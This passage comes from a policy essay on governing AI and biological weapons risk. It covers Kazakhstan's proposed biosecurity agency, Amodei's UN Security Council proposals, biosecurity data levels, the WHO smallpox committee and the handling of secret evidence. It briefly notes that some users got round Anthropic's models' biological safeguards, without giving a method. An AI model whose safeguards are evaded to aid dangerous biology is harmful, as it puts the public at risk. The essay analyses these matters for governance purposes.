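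The last four recommendations concern international cooperation. One is that governments consider "a process or mechanism" to give members of the Biological Weapons Convention scientific support on AI and other new technologies. The advisory mechanism would provide this support if the members agreed on it. Another is that governments take part in dialogues "to investigate international agreements, institutions, or other international measures", which a government could do by sending a representative to a conference. The remaining two are for a national point of contact and for ways to share information about threats.

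The proposal is probably vague so that all the signatories could agree to it. Institutes in Tianjin and Baltimore can both support exploring an institution, but they might well have disagreed about who would run it.

INHR wants governments to test for biological "capabilities of concern" but doesn't list them, which leaves governments with the hard part of deciding which capabilities count. Even if 30 countries followed the advice conscientiously, each could define the hazards differently. INHR also wants governments to share guidelines and best practices, which would help, but its recommendations include no way to settle disagreements.

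### Kazakhstan's agency

The oldest and most complete proposal is for an International Agency for Biological Safety, which President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan suggested to the UN General Assembly in September 2020. Kazakhstan's *Concept note on the creation of an International Agency for Biological Safety* would make the agency accountable to the UN Security Council.

Proposing that the agency answer to the Security Council was an unfortunate choice, because some members of the Biological Weapons Convention objected that an agency built on their treaty should answer to them, and because any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the Council's decisions. By November 2024, when Kazakhstan submitted its *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security*, it had moved control to the treaty's members. The agency would report to the General Assembly every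 year and to the Security Council only when appropriate.

"Safety" had also become "Security". The World Health Organization uses "biosafety" to mean preventing accidents and "biosecurity" to mean mainly preventing theft and misuse, and diplomats at the UN preferred "security".

Kazakhstan's *Possible elements of a Draft Statute of an International Agency* (2024) describes how the agency would work. Only members of the convention could join. They would meet in a conference every year, with one vote each, and elect an executive council. The council's seats would be divided among the world's regions, but Kazakhstan left the numbers blank. A director-general would run a technical secretariat, whose staff could not take instructions from any government.

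The secretariat would receive the declarations that members now send to the convention's four-person support unit, and would take over the unit's money and staff for that work. It would also run a fund and a database for cooperation, and host the scientific advisory mechanism. Members would pay according to the UN's scale of contributions, and a country two years behind on its payments would lose its vote. This funding would be more secure than the UN panel's, although Kazakhstan hopes voluntary donations will support some activities, including science.

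Under the draft, the conference should decide matters of substance by consensus "as far as possible", which implies that members might vote if consensus failed. Governments that have used the convention's veto would surely notice this provision, which could matter more than the proposed organisational structure.

The agency would check compliance under an annex that members have yet to write, and until then it would plan and prepare. Kazakhstan defends this order by noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency existed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it inspections to carry out in countries without nuclear weapons. The precedent is fair, but it shows only that an agency can be set up before its verification rules are agreed. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have failed to agree on verification since 2001, so the new agency could wait a long time before it can check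 compliance.

According to The Astana Times' *Experts Discuss Kazakhstan’s Initiative to Create Global Agency to Address Biosecurity Issues*, experts who discussed the plan raised more practical worries, especially that inspections could leak confidential information and intellectual property, and that the agency would overlap with other organisations. Under the 2024 draft, a separate annex would cover confidentiality. To address overlap, Kazakhstan proposes mapping the existing bodies first. It also argues that one agency would be cheaper than several separate mechanisms, which is plausible, but it gives no budget.

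The updated concept paper mentions AI only once, in a list of fast-moving technologies, after gene editing and DNA recombination. If members created the agency, its scientists could advise on AI models, because the agency would include the advisory mechanism, but nobody there would be responsible for setting a hazard boundary.

Support for the proposed agency has been mild. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation welcomed the idea in 2023. In November 2024, a General Assembly committee adopted a resolution without a vote that encouraged the treaty's working group to consider further measures, "including the possibility of an international agency". The Kazakh foreign ministry held a seminar on the proposal in Almaty in October 2025. The Trench's *IABS five years later* called the timing perfect because the working group's chair had just published his draft report. A year later, the foreign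 minister, Mukhtar Tleuberdi, was still inviting countries to take part, at a forum on collective security in Moscow, according to *Казахстан выступил за создание международного агентства по биобезопасности* (2026) by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

### Amodei's ban, and the tests behind it

On 23 September 2026, Amodei spoke by video to the UN Security Council at a meeting France had convened on AI and international security. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

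His proposal had three parts, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Countries should start with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They should build evaluation and verification systems so that governments can assess the most advanced models and check whether others keep their commitments. They should also adopt global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a way to notify one another of serious AI incidents.

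The proposed ban on biological weapons made with AI drew the most press coverage but would change the least, because the Biological Weapons Convention already covers such weapons. A new agreement could bring in the few countries outside the treaty and might push governments to update their criminal law. It would also be a useful reminder of the existing prohibition at a difficult time for the treaty. However, it would share the treaty's main limitation for this purpose, which is that the prohibition depends on intent.

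Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), however, conclude in *The INTENT Framework* that the broad, intent-based definition is resilient and can adapt to future technology. They are right about it as a definition of a weapon, but the tiers of risk assessment they also propose for putting it into practice are closer to what a model developer needs.

The second and third parts of Amodei's proposal could produce one kind of hazard boundary, a risk threshold. A common test has to specify which biological abilities to look for, whom the model is helping, and what it is compared with. Somebody would have to choose OpenAI's 2021 baseline, Anthropic's 2023 baseline, or another one. They would also have to decide what score is too high, unless the standard covered only the method and left the pass mark to each country. In Xinhua's account, Amodei didn't name an institution to do this or say who would belong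 to it or pay for it.

He has an obvious interest in common tests, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors. That is a weak objection here, because Sam Altman of OpenAI, the competitor with the most to lose from a standard written to suit Anthropic, asked the same meeting for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, gave a better reason for caution. He thinks the biggest danger is "asymmetry" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and wants more use of open-source AI to spread control. Any standard for biology would have to deal with that disagreement, because safeguards don't last long on a model whose weights are public.

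Governments disagreed about whether AI needs new global rules. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the UK would seek a single set of global standards when it takes over the G20 next year (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Most countries have no seat of their own in the G20, but a smaller group might find it easier to agree on a text. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure".

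### The American offer

Exactly a year earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", according to *At the U.N., Trump Proclaims Strong Will to Lead Global Fight* (2025), an article from Foreign Policy Blogs.

The system would use AI to look for weapons programmes. It would not inspect AI itself, so even a very good version would not affect what a language model may tell a student.

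Trump gave no further details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* is dismissive, as its title suggests, but it takes one thing seriously. Trump seems to have read the passage from a prepared text, so it was probably the policy of the whole administration rather than improvised. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, was more hopeful, though he thought the treaty's members would also have to shift their positions. American opposition had ended the last serious attempt at verification in 2001, so American support gave some reason for hope.

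A system of this sort might compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, its imports and satellite images of its laboratories, and flag discrepancies. It would start with poor data, since many members struggle to complete their declarations. It would also be hard for one member to build software that "everyone can trust". Iran and many friendlier governments would want to know what data the system was trained on and who could change it.

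### Designs, passing calls and the hazard boundary

The proposals are at very different stages. Kazakhstan has written a statute with numbered articles. NTI already runs a forum and has compared options for what it might become. Amodei has listed things to agree on, INHR has written a sentence or two about institutions, and Trump has made a promise.

None of these proposals designs an assessment panel like the IPCC only for AI and biology. INHR's "process or mechanism" for scientific support comes closest, but the proposal for it is only one sentence long. A design would have to cover who nominates the experts, whether governments approve the text, and how the experts would see evidence that companies keep private. Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention have spent years on these questions.

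| Proposal | Stage | What it would do about the hazard boundary |
|---|---|---|
| AIxBio Global Forum | Operating, no formal powers | Discuss it and suggest safeguards |
| Forum inside an ICAO-style agency | One of NTI's long-term options | Could set it |
| IBBIS | Operating, no formal powers | Helps companies screen DNA, a neighbouring problem |
| INHR recommendations | Endorsed by 14 organisations | Leave it to each government |
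| Kazakhstan's agency | Draft statute, no agreement | Host scientists who could advise on it |
| Amodei's ban | Proposed to the Security Council | Nothing directly, as a ban turns on intent |
| Amodei's common testing standards | Proposed to the Security Council | Could set a threshold for what models can do |
| US verification system | Announced in a speech | Nothing |

Even the two proposals that could set a boundary would set different ones. An agency that writes standards for training data could decide how developers should treat the study of virus mutations that one developer keeps, another filters out and a third keeps but won't discuss. A common test would let all three continue as they are, provided their finished models stayed below the threshold. Developers would presumably prefer the test. It is also easier to revise, because changing it doesn't in itself require anyone to retrain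 a model from scratch, although a model that fails the new version may need retraining.

### Lewis's case against an agreement

James Lewis thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that such an agreement needs conditions that don't exist. The Center for European Policy Analysis published the paper three weeks before Amodei spoke.

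Lewis argues that the parties must see the same threat. American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when they still remembered the Second World War. The parties must also agree that the threat needs a joint response, but Lewis finds China and Russia unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. He also thinks the group must be small, so he rules out starting at the UN, whose membership is too diffuse. He opposes including private organisations as equals because they risk "turning negotiations into seminars".

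Biology makes all this harder. Lewis recalls that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. He also cites a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. Lewis describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the American allegation concerned an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, a chemical weapon.

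Lewis also doubts that AI changes the danger much. In his view, biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and may infect the attacker. He says nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car, but this leaves out the Japanese army's attacks on China in the Second World War and the anthrax letters of 2001. The weapons may be easy to make for a state with trained staff, but barely one in twenty of Active Site's novices finished the core laboratory tasks, with or without AI. The fear of infecting one's own side also restrains an army more than it restrains a group that wants a pandemic.

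His political argument is stronger, but how much damage it does depends on the proposal.

Lewis's argument hardly applies to the forum or the INHR group. Discussions don't need to be verified, and Chinese experts have put their names to both texts. Both are seminars of the sort Lewis dislikes, and neither is presented as a negotiation. They may help meet his first condition, a shared view of the risks, because reaching one is the forum's first job. But this help is limited, because the leaders he has in mind learned from a near-disaster rather than a white paper, and a professor in Tianjin doesn't speak for the Chinese government.

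Kazakhstan's proposed agency is more vulnerable to criticism because it would be open to 188 countries, making it about as diffuse as the UN, and its verification annex would face the brewery problem. Yet Lewis himself says that managing AI risk means asking what supplements existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention need. An agency built on the convention is one possible answer, and its work on declarations, cooperation and scientific advice wouldn't need the annex.

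The argument does not rule out Amodei's ban taken alone, because China, Russia and the United States already belong to a treaty that forbids biological weapons and could in principle repeat the promise with AI in the text. But repeating it would add little. An agreement would add more if it checked commitments and set common tests, and Lewis's conditions apply in full to those tasks. He may be too pessimistic about China. Borenstein and Peltz report that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Kratsios's speech two days later suggests that Washington is at least as large an obstacle as Beijing.

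The 1998 Sudan bombing is the best argument against the American offer, although it concerned chemical weapons. Analysts had satellite images and a physical sample and still got it wrong. An AI system might weigh such evidence better, but it would have the same kind of evidence to work with, and a government that wanted to act could cite the system's result as justification. Lewis notes that remote verification is difficult without consent, so the system would still need permission for on-site inspections, which the convention has never provided.

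In talks on conventional arms, he writes, China was always careful to propose limits that covered American weapons and spared its own. Any government could do the same when negotiating a hazard threshold for AI. A government whose companies keep their model weights private could propose strict rules on publishing weights, while one whose companies publish theirs could propose a capability limit that covers only the most advanced closed models. Each could argue, perhaps sincerely, that its proposal protects public safety.

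## Biosecurity expertise and access to sensitive evidence

An expert body could help governments judge proposals like these, because people who understand biological AI models can distinguish limits that reduce risk from limits that mainly burden a rival. But very few people know both biology and AI well enough, and much of the evidence they would need is secret.

### What the experts would have to know

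Several kinds of experts could help assess the study of virus mutations that the three developers handled differently. A virologist could judge whether the mutations would matter in a virus that has to survive and spread. A machine-learning researcher could estimate whether a model would gain anything from the paper that it hadn't already learned from thousands of others. An experienced laboratory scientist would know where such projects usually fail, and a vaccine developer would know what the field loses if models can't discuss them. Intelligence agencies may know whether anyone has tried to misuse this kind of work.

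Experts in computer science and biology rarely sit on the same committee. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* criticizes analyses of AI in the life sciences for not always drawing on true experts in either field.

The UN panel is strong on computer science. Its members' official biographies, on the UN's *Panel Members* page, allow a rough count of the rest. The rule here is that a member counts if the biography names health, medicine or biology as part of their training or work. Three of the 40 do:

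- Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind
- Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician and is chief AI officer at PATH, a global health organisation
- Lior Rokach, whose research covers healthcare and bioinformatics as well as cybersecurity

Adji Bousso Dieng is a borderline case, since she works on AI and "the natural sciences". Carlos Coello Coello doesn't count, because his algorithms borrow ideas from biology but aren't about it. None of the 40 biographies mentions biosecurity or virology.

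A count based on biographies understates what the members know. Vukosi Marivate briefed the Trieste rehearsal on how South Africans use AI to manage disease, but his biography doesn't mention it. Bengio signed NTI's statement on biosecurity risks and chairs a safety report that covers them. Reviewing the members' publications would probably identify several more with some work on health. It is less likely to identify a specialist in dangerous pathogens, who would presumably have mentioned that expertise in their biography.

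When Guterres announced the panel's members, Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) accurately listed public health among their fields. But someone who can assess an AI tool for reading scans may not know whether a protein model makes it easier to enhance a virus. A panel with such a broad remit can't give many seats to biology, so any brief it writes on the subject will depend heavily on outside experts.

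### Two ideas of risk

AI specialists tend to start by asking what a model can do, for whom, and compared with what. AI companies word their thresholds the same way. Biosecurity specialists have traditionally started with organisms and laboratories, and their usual tools are lists of dangerous pathogens, rules about who may hold them, and reviews of experiments before they begin.

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, brought more than 50 experts from both fields to a roundtable in Washington. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), several participants thought existing safeguards assume that only a few well-resourced institutions can do dangerous biology. Widely available chatbots weaken that assumption. Others pointed out that laboratory work still depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by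 doing, and that the same experiment can give different results in different places.

People who test AI models may mistake an impressive answer for a real-world ability, and people who work in laboratories may assume that today's practical obstacles will last. The Federation of American Scientists warns policymakers against both mistakes.

AI specialists and biosecurity specialists would also put safeguards in different places. AI specialists would tend to focus on the training data or the model's refusals. Many biosecurity specialists would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA, and the roundtable's participants thought safeguards outside the model were currently the most practical. A body made up only of AI specialists might spend years refining safeguards inside the model when a check elsewhere would have reduced the risk more.

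### Laboratory accidents

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, argues that accidents deserve more attention in the debate about AI and biology, most of which concerns people who want to cause harm. Laboratory accidents have long occurred in both legitimate research and weapons programmes. AI lets more people attempt advanced work, which may raise the total number of accidents even if each project is as safe as before. Some of these newcomers will be "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who mean no harm but work outside the usual safety rules.

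A recent case shows how hard such people are to classify. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had got round its models' biological safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that Anthropic described them as "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm. The case was probably a false alarm if only deliberate misuse matters, but if accidents matter too, the risk depends on how safe the users' laboratories are, which Anthropic may have no way of knowing.

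GovAI proposes four first steps. Developers would require users to prove good biosafety before giving them access to models with high-risk biological abilities. A central registry would collect incidents and near misses involving AI. Insurers, funders and investors would check safety standards. Automated laboratories would have containment rules, including rules for when an experiment must stop.

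The first measure would change the hazard boundary, since a user's access would depend on their laboratory as well as their identity and intentions. Even a careful scientist might lose access if her institute were poorly equipped. Including accidents would, however, make the subject easier for the UN panel, because accidents in civilian laboratories fall within its mandate and it could study them without suggesting that any government had broken a treaty.

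The main objection to covering accidents is that they are numerous and mostly minor, so they could take up all of a small body's time. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues want to prioritize pandemic-scale harm, and they acknowledge that normal biosafety practice gives more attention to smaller, more common risks. GovAI doesn't really disagree, because it presents biosafety as a foundation for measures against catastrophe, not a replacement for them. A sensible compromise would be for the body to cover accidents involving pathogens that could spread widely and leave the rest to local safety officers.

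### A list of worrying capabilities

Two groups of experts have tried to write down a boundary that others could use. The first, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), published *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* in PLOS Computational Biology. They matched each of 13 categories of risky research from a 2024 US government policy with things an AI model might one day do.

Nine of the categories cover dual-use research in general, such as work that makes a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, infect new hosts or escape detection. The other four concern pathogens that could cause a human pandemic. When the paper came out, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the AI abilities it lists, the design of virus variants that evade immunity. Pannu and colleagues present the abilities as examples and don't claim the list is complete.

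They chose abilities over a list of named pathogens because an AI model might help create something that is on no list. People who rely on a list may also stop looking for new dangers. But they concede that a list has a big advantage, because everyone can tell whether anthrax is on it. A model's ability to "increase transmissibility" is a matter of degree, and somebody has to measure it.

Measuring an AI model's dangerous biological capabilities is hard. A language model can be tested with written questions, but a biological AI model needs computational tasks designed for its type. Tests of Evo 2, for instance, reused an existing benchmark that scores predictions about proteins. The only sure way to find out whether a dangerous design works is to make it, which could cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use harmless stand-ins.

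Nobody is responsible for maintaining the list. Pannu and colleagues want governments and developers to turn it into standard tests, and they say that thresholds need regular updating, but not how often. The list takes its categories from a 2024 US policy. About 14 months after they published the list, the White House replaced that policy with one that mostly leaves purely computational research alone, according to the Congressional Research Service. The biology hasn't changed, but the list has lost some authority because the policy it was based on is no longer in force.

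### Security levels for data

The second attempt concerns the data that goes into a model. More than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference, held 50 years after the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, endorsed controls on data that could help people misuse AI. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) trace the idea of biosecurity data levels to that conference. A group including Bloomfield and Pannu proposed the levels in *Science* in February 2026, and a companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues gives the details.

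| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below (the vast majority of biological data) | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users with managed, logged access |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
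| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known strains | Users who pass screening beforehand |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they would send their code to the data and could take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way. Training a large AI model inside such a system would need much more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for it so that small laboratories can comply.

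New data like those in the mutation study would probably fall into level 3 or 4. The study itself would stay open because the scheme covers only newly created data. This avoids a hopeless attempt to recall data that are already public, but it also means the levels would become important only gradually, as new experiments replaced old ones.

Governments would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, so that vaccine makers could share data quickly. That seems right, but data released in an emergency stay public permanently.

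The scheme also depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' view, which may be wrong, that the most dangerous data is functional data, meaning records of what a particular mutation does. If models can work out a mutation's effects from genetic sequences alone, most of the sensitive material is in level 1. Some models already predict how fit a virus is without functional data, and Bloomfield and colleagues say the levels would need revision if this approach generalises.

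Bloomfield and colleagues are clearer than most about who would be in charge. Under their proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules and revisit them "regularly", though they again give no interval. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting any, a local committee would check the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would take the most worrying cases. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent tribunal. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want a research funder to run the system, because they think funders are too close to the scientists they support to judge the risks neutrally.

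This design is American, and the authors accept that it will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts something similar. Chan and colleagues still described the levels as a proposal in September 2026.

### How the smallpox committee sets limits

The World Health Organization (WHO) has shown that an international expert committee can limit dangerous biology. Now that smallpox has disappeared, only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian institute near Novosibirsk, may keep the variola virus that causes it. The committee, which WHO convened in 1999, oversees all research with the live virus, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

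According to *Are We Prepared in Case of a Possible Smallpox-Like Disease Emergence?*, a scientist who wants to use the virus must submit a proposal to the committee and get WHO's official approval before starting. In 2014, WHO received one new proposal and did not approve it. The committee meets every year and reports to the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member governments make decisions. Inspectors visit both laboratories every two years and last visited Atlanta in spring 2026. WHO publishes a report even on a site as sensitive as Atlanta.

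The limit on DNA took longer to develop. The National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) records that an earlier WHO committee made recommendations on fragments of the virus's genome in 1994. When the newer committee took up the subject, it had to send its advice on distributing the DNA to WHO's biosafety advisers and then to the older committee for a final ruling (WHO 2004). Miller, in *7 recommendations on smallpox*, reported that the committee wanted to let laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20% of the genome, a figure now read as a limit, and that WHO had yet to approve the proposal.

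Synthetic biology then made a review necessary. In April 2015 WHO gathered scientists to examine the technical evidence, and in June a separate advisory group used their work to assess the implications for public health. WHO (2017) says it updated its recommendations on the DNA afterwards, with input from the smallpox committee.

Under the resulting rules, no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome, and WHO forbids any attempt to recreate the virus, according to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*. Many countries follow the 20% rule and some go further, but *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* states that most biologists don't know WHO's guidelines exist.

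The committee has the expertise that the UN panel lacks. WHO lists a chair from a British defence laboratory and 16 other members, among them virologists, current and former government scientists and a synthetic biologist. Each of the two laboratories that hold the virus also sends a representative. These representatives have an interest in continuing the research, but they also have knowledge of it that nobody else has. A body on AI would face the same difficulty in deciding whether to include scientists from Anthropic or OpenAI.

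Other parts of the smallpox example apply less well to biological AI models. Smallpox is one virus with two lawful holders, both answerable to governments, while there are many biological AI models and anyone can copy the open ones. More importantly, WHO has managed to limit who may hold the physical material, but the 20% rule restricts only DNA, not sequence data. Scientists have published the complete genetic sequences of about 50 strains, so a developer could train a model on all of them without breaking the rule.

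### Temporary groups under the chemical weapons treaty

The smallpox committee can rely on much the same specialists from year to year, but a body on AI would need different people for protein models, chatbots and automated laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a way of finding such specialists.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members serve as individuals. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons appoints them from candidates nominated by governments. If the board lacks expertise on a subject, the Director-General can consult its members and create a temporary working group with outside specialists. The group receives a set of questions and a time limit, usually about two years. It reports to the board, which reviews the findings and sends recommendations to the Director-General, who responds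 and informs the member governments.

One such group studied how to analyse toxins from living organisms, a subject that overlaps with the Biological Weapons Convention. A more recent group examined AI. A machine-learning engineer can join a group to work on a single question without becoming a treaty expert, and the permanent board can keep the engineer from misunderstanding the chemistry.

The drawback is that the specialists leave when the group closes, so someone has to notice when their advice goes out of date. The specialists also have only an advisory role. The treaty identifies hazards through its lists of controlled chemicals, which only governments can change.

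Meyer's draft for the Biological Weapons Convention would copy the temporary groups. The UN panel could get some of the same benefit with fewer resources by inviting a few virologists and laboratory safety experts to help write one thematic brief.

### Who holds the evidence

Even the right experts would struggle with access only to public evidence. Developers keep much of the evidence private, and governments hold unpublished intelligence about weapons programmes and, in some cases, unpublished test results. Open research also lags behind current models. At the Washington roundtable, one participant pointed out that studies shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

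Companies sometimes have a good reason for keeping tests private. Questions that measure dangerous knowledge can reveal some of it, and Pannu and colleagues report that some companies have withheld their biological tests as information hazards. But outsiders then can't judge the results. For example, one early Anthropic threshold referred to a 25% gain in accuracy on a set of advanced questions, compared with using Google alone, and nobody outside the company could tell how serious that gain would be without seeing the questions.

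The rules that define which data are sensitive can themselves be an information hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues want these rules to specify virus families, types of data and quantities, so that scientists can apply them without much judgement. This detail would make the rules fairer and quicker to use, but it would also give an attacker a ranked guide to the data most worth stealing.

Publishing evidence about biological risks becomes dangerous when it includes fine detail, such as a list of the datasets that improve a model most. Governments have published broad categories such as "increased transmissibility" for years, and an attacker learns nothing from seeing them again. The 20% rule for smallpox is also harmless to publish because everyone already knows the virus is dangerous.

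### Open reports, secret annexes and cleared experts

An international body on AI and biology could work entirely in the open, as the UN panel does now. Anybody could then check its sources, including scientists from countries that distrust Washington or Beijing. But the body might have to leave out its strongest evidence and use phrases like "poorly understood" instead. A health ministry couldn't tell from such a phrase whether the answer is unknown or being withheld. Findings based on the weaker evidence that remains may also be wrong.

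A second option is a public report with a confidential annex. The Washington roundtable proposed a version of this, with general findings for the public and a protected channel for sensitive details. Pannu and colleagues similarly suggest a secure system through which developers could share tests with each other and their governments. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had already asked the US government, in its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), for a forum where officials, companies and biosecurity experts could exchange information.

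These proposals are manageable within one country or among a few companies. At the UN, somebody would have to decide which governments receive the annex. If all of them do, it will probably leak, and it may reach the people who pose the threats it describes. In 1980, an annex sent to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention would have gone to the Soviet Union, which was running a secret biological weapons programme. If only some governments receive it, the others will reasonably ask why they should accept conclusions based on evidence that their rivals can see and they can't.

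The third option is to let a few members with security clearance read the evidence and tell the rest what it supports. This keeps the number of readers small and might persuade a company to share test results that it would never send to 193 governments. But national governments grant clearances, and the United States is very unlikely to clear a Chinese expert to read its intelligence. The subgroup would tend to come from countries that already hold the secrets. If five of the UN panel's 40 members saw the evidence, the other 35 would be endorsing a finding on trust, and the public would be relying on a panel most of whose members had not seen the evidence.

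The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a separate annex on confidentiality, has had some success in protecting sensitive information. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons classifies what its inspectors learn in chemical plants and limits who may read it. However, governments agreed to those rules as part of a treaty that gave them inspections in return, and an advisory panel has much less to offer them in exchange for sensitive evidence.

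A mixture of openness and secrecy would probably damage trust least. The body could publish its categories, methods and reasons, and withhold only the test questions and the most detailed data rules. For each finding that depends on secret material, it could name the members who saw the material and record whether any of them disagreed. Harmless proxy tests would let outside scientists check the method without handling dangerous material. Developers could also run a common set of secret questions under independent supervision, which would give the body comparable scores without requiring it to collect every company's own tests.

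Some people would still have to accept decisions they couldn't fully examine. A virologist in Lagos, for example, might learn that her new dataset belongs in level 4 but not be allowed to see the evidence for that decision. The appeals process that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would help her only if the people hearing her appeal had access to the secret evidence.

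## Legitimacy and the consent of governments and companies

A virologist who has to accept a decision she can't check will want to know who made it and what gave them the authority. So will her government and any company that has to change its model because of the decision.

An international body can earn acceptance in three ways. Governments may trust how it chose its members, they may have had a say in what it wrote, or enough people may already follow its rules that everyone else does too. The Australia Group relies heavily on the third. Most countries never gave it a mandate, but its members use its lists to control exports, so anyone buying a listed pathogen from a member country is subject to those controls.

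### The vote on the forty members

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Mexico regretted this, as did Uruguay, which spoke for the developing countries' bloc.

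Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach" beyond the UN's authority and skill. According to AP, she told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and added, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained of "the non-transparent way" the UN had picked the members. The American delegation wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

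The panel can't even make recommendations, so the complaint about dictating doesn't fit it very well. The complaint would apply to a UN body that told developers which viral sequences to leave out of their training data. An attempt to turn the panel into a standard-setter would therefore probably meet more American resistance than the panel has met so far.

The complaint about selection has more substance. Three UN bodies (the ITU, UNESCO and Gill's office) reviewed the candidates, and governments then had to vote on all 40 names at once. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, a Russian member who is a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. It could register this objection in the vote only by withholding support from the other 39 as well. If a biology panel were chosen the same way, a government that suspected one biologist of ties to a weapons laboratory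 would face the same choice.

Two Americans serve on the panel despite American opposition to it. They are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a linguist retired from the University of Colorado. Two other members are from China: Haitao Song, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. All four serve as individuals. They can tell their colleagues how AI research works in their countries but can't make commitments for their governments.

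### Where the leading models come from

American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13, according to figures in the panel's July report for the United Nations. If every government except those of the United States and China adopted a hazard boundary and applied it to its own developers, the boundary would cover about one in eight notable models.

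So a boundary for general language models doesn't need all 193 UN member states to sign, but the governments of the United States and China would at least have to let their companies comply.

China's vote for the panel is weak evidence that it would accept a shared list of biological hazards. Voting for a panel that can't prescribe anything committed it to very little, and the Chinese delegate used the occasion to ask for more work on capacity-building. China is also setting up its own organisation. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A month earlier, 34 countries had joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. If each camp wrote its own list of biological hazards, a user who disliked the limits set by one list could switch to a model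 built under the other.

The two governments have some room to agree, because neither gains from a pandemic that someone else starts. Both could apply a narrow rule at home, such as a ban on training openly available models on data about how to make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous, without conceding that the UN has any authority over them. That may be the most a global boundary can achieve in the next few years.

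Agreement between the United States and China would matter less for biological AI models, whose development is much less concentrated. The survey that Chan and colleagues cite found tools in 76 countries. A university group can build a useful protein model for less than a leading AI company spends in a day, and its government may never have considered the subject.

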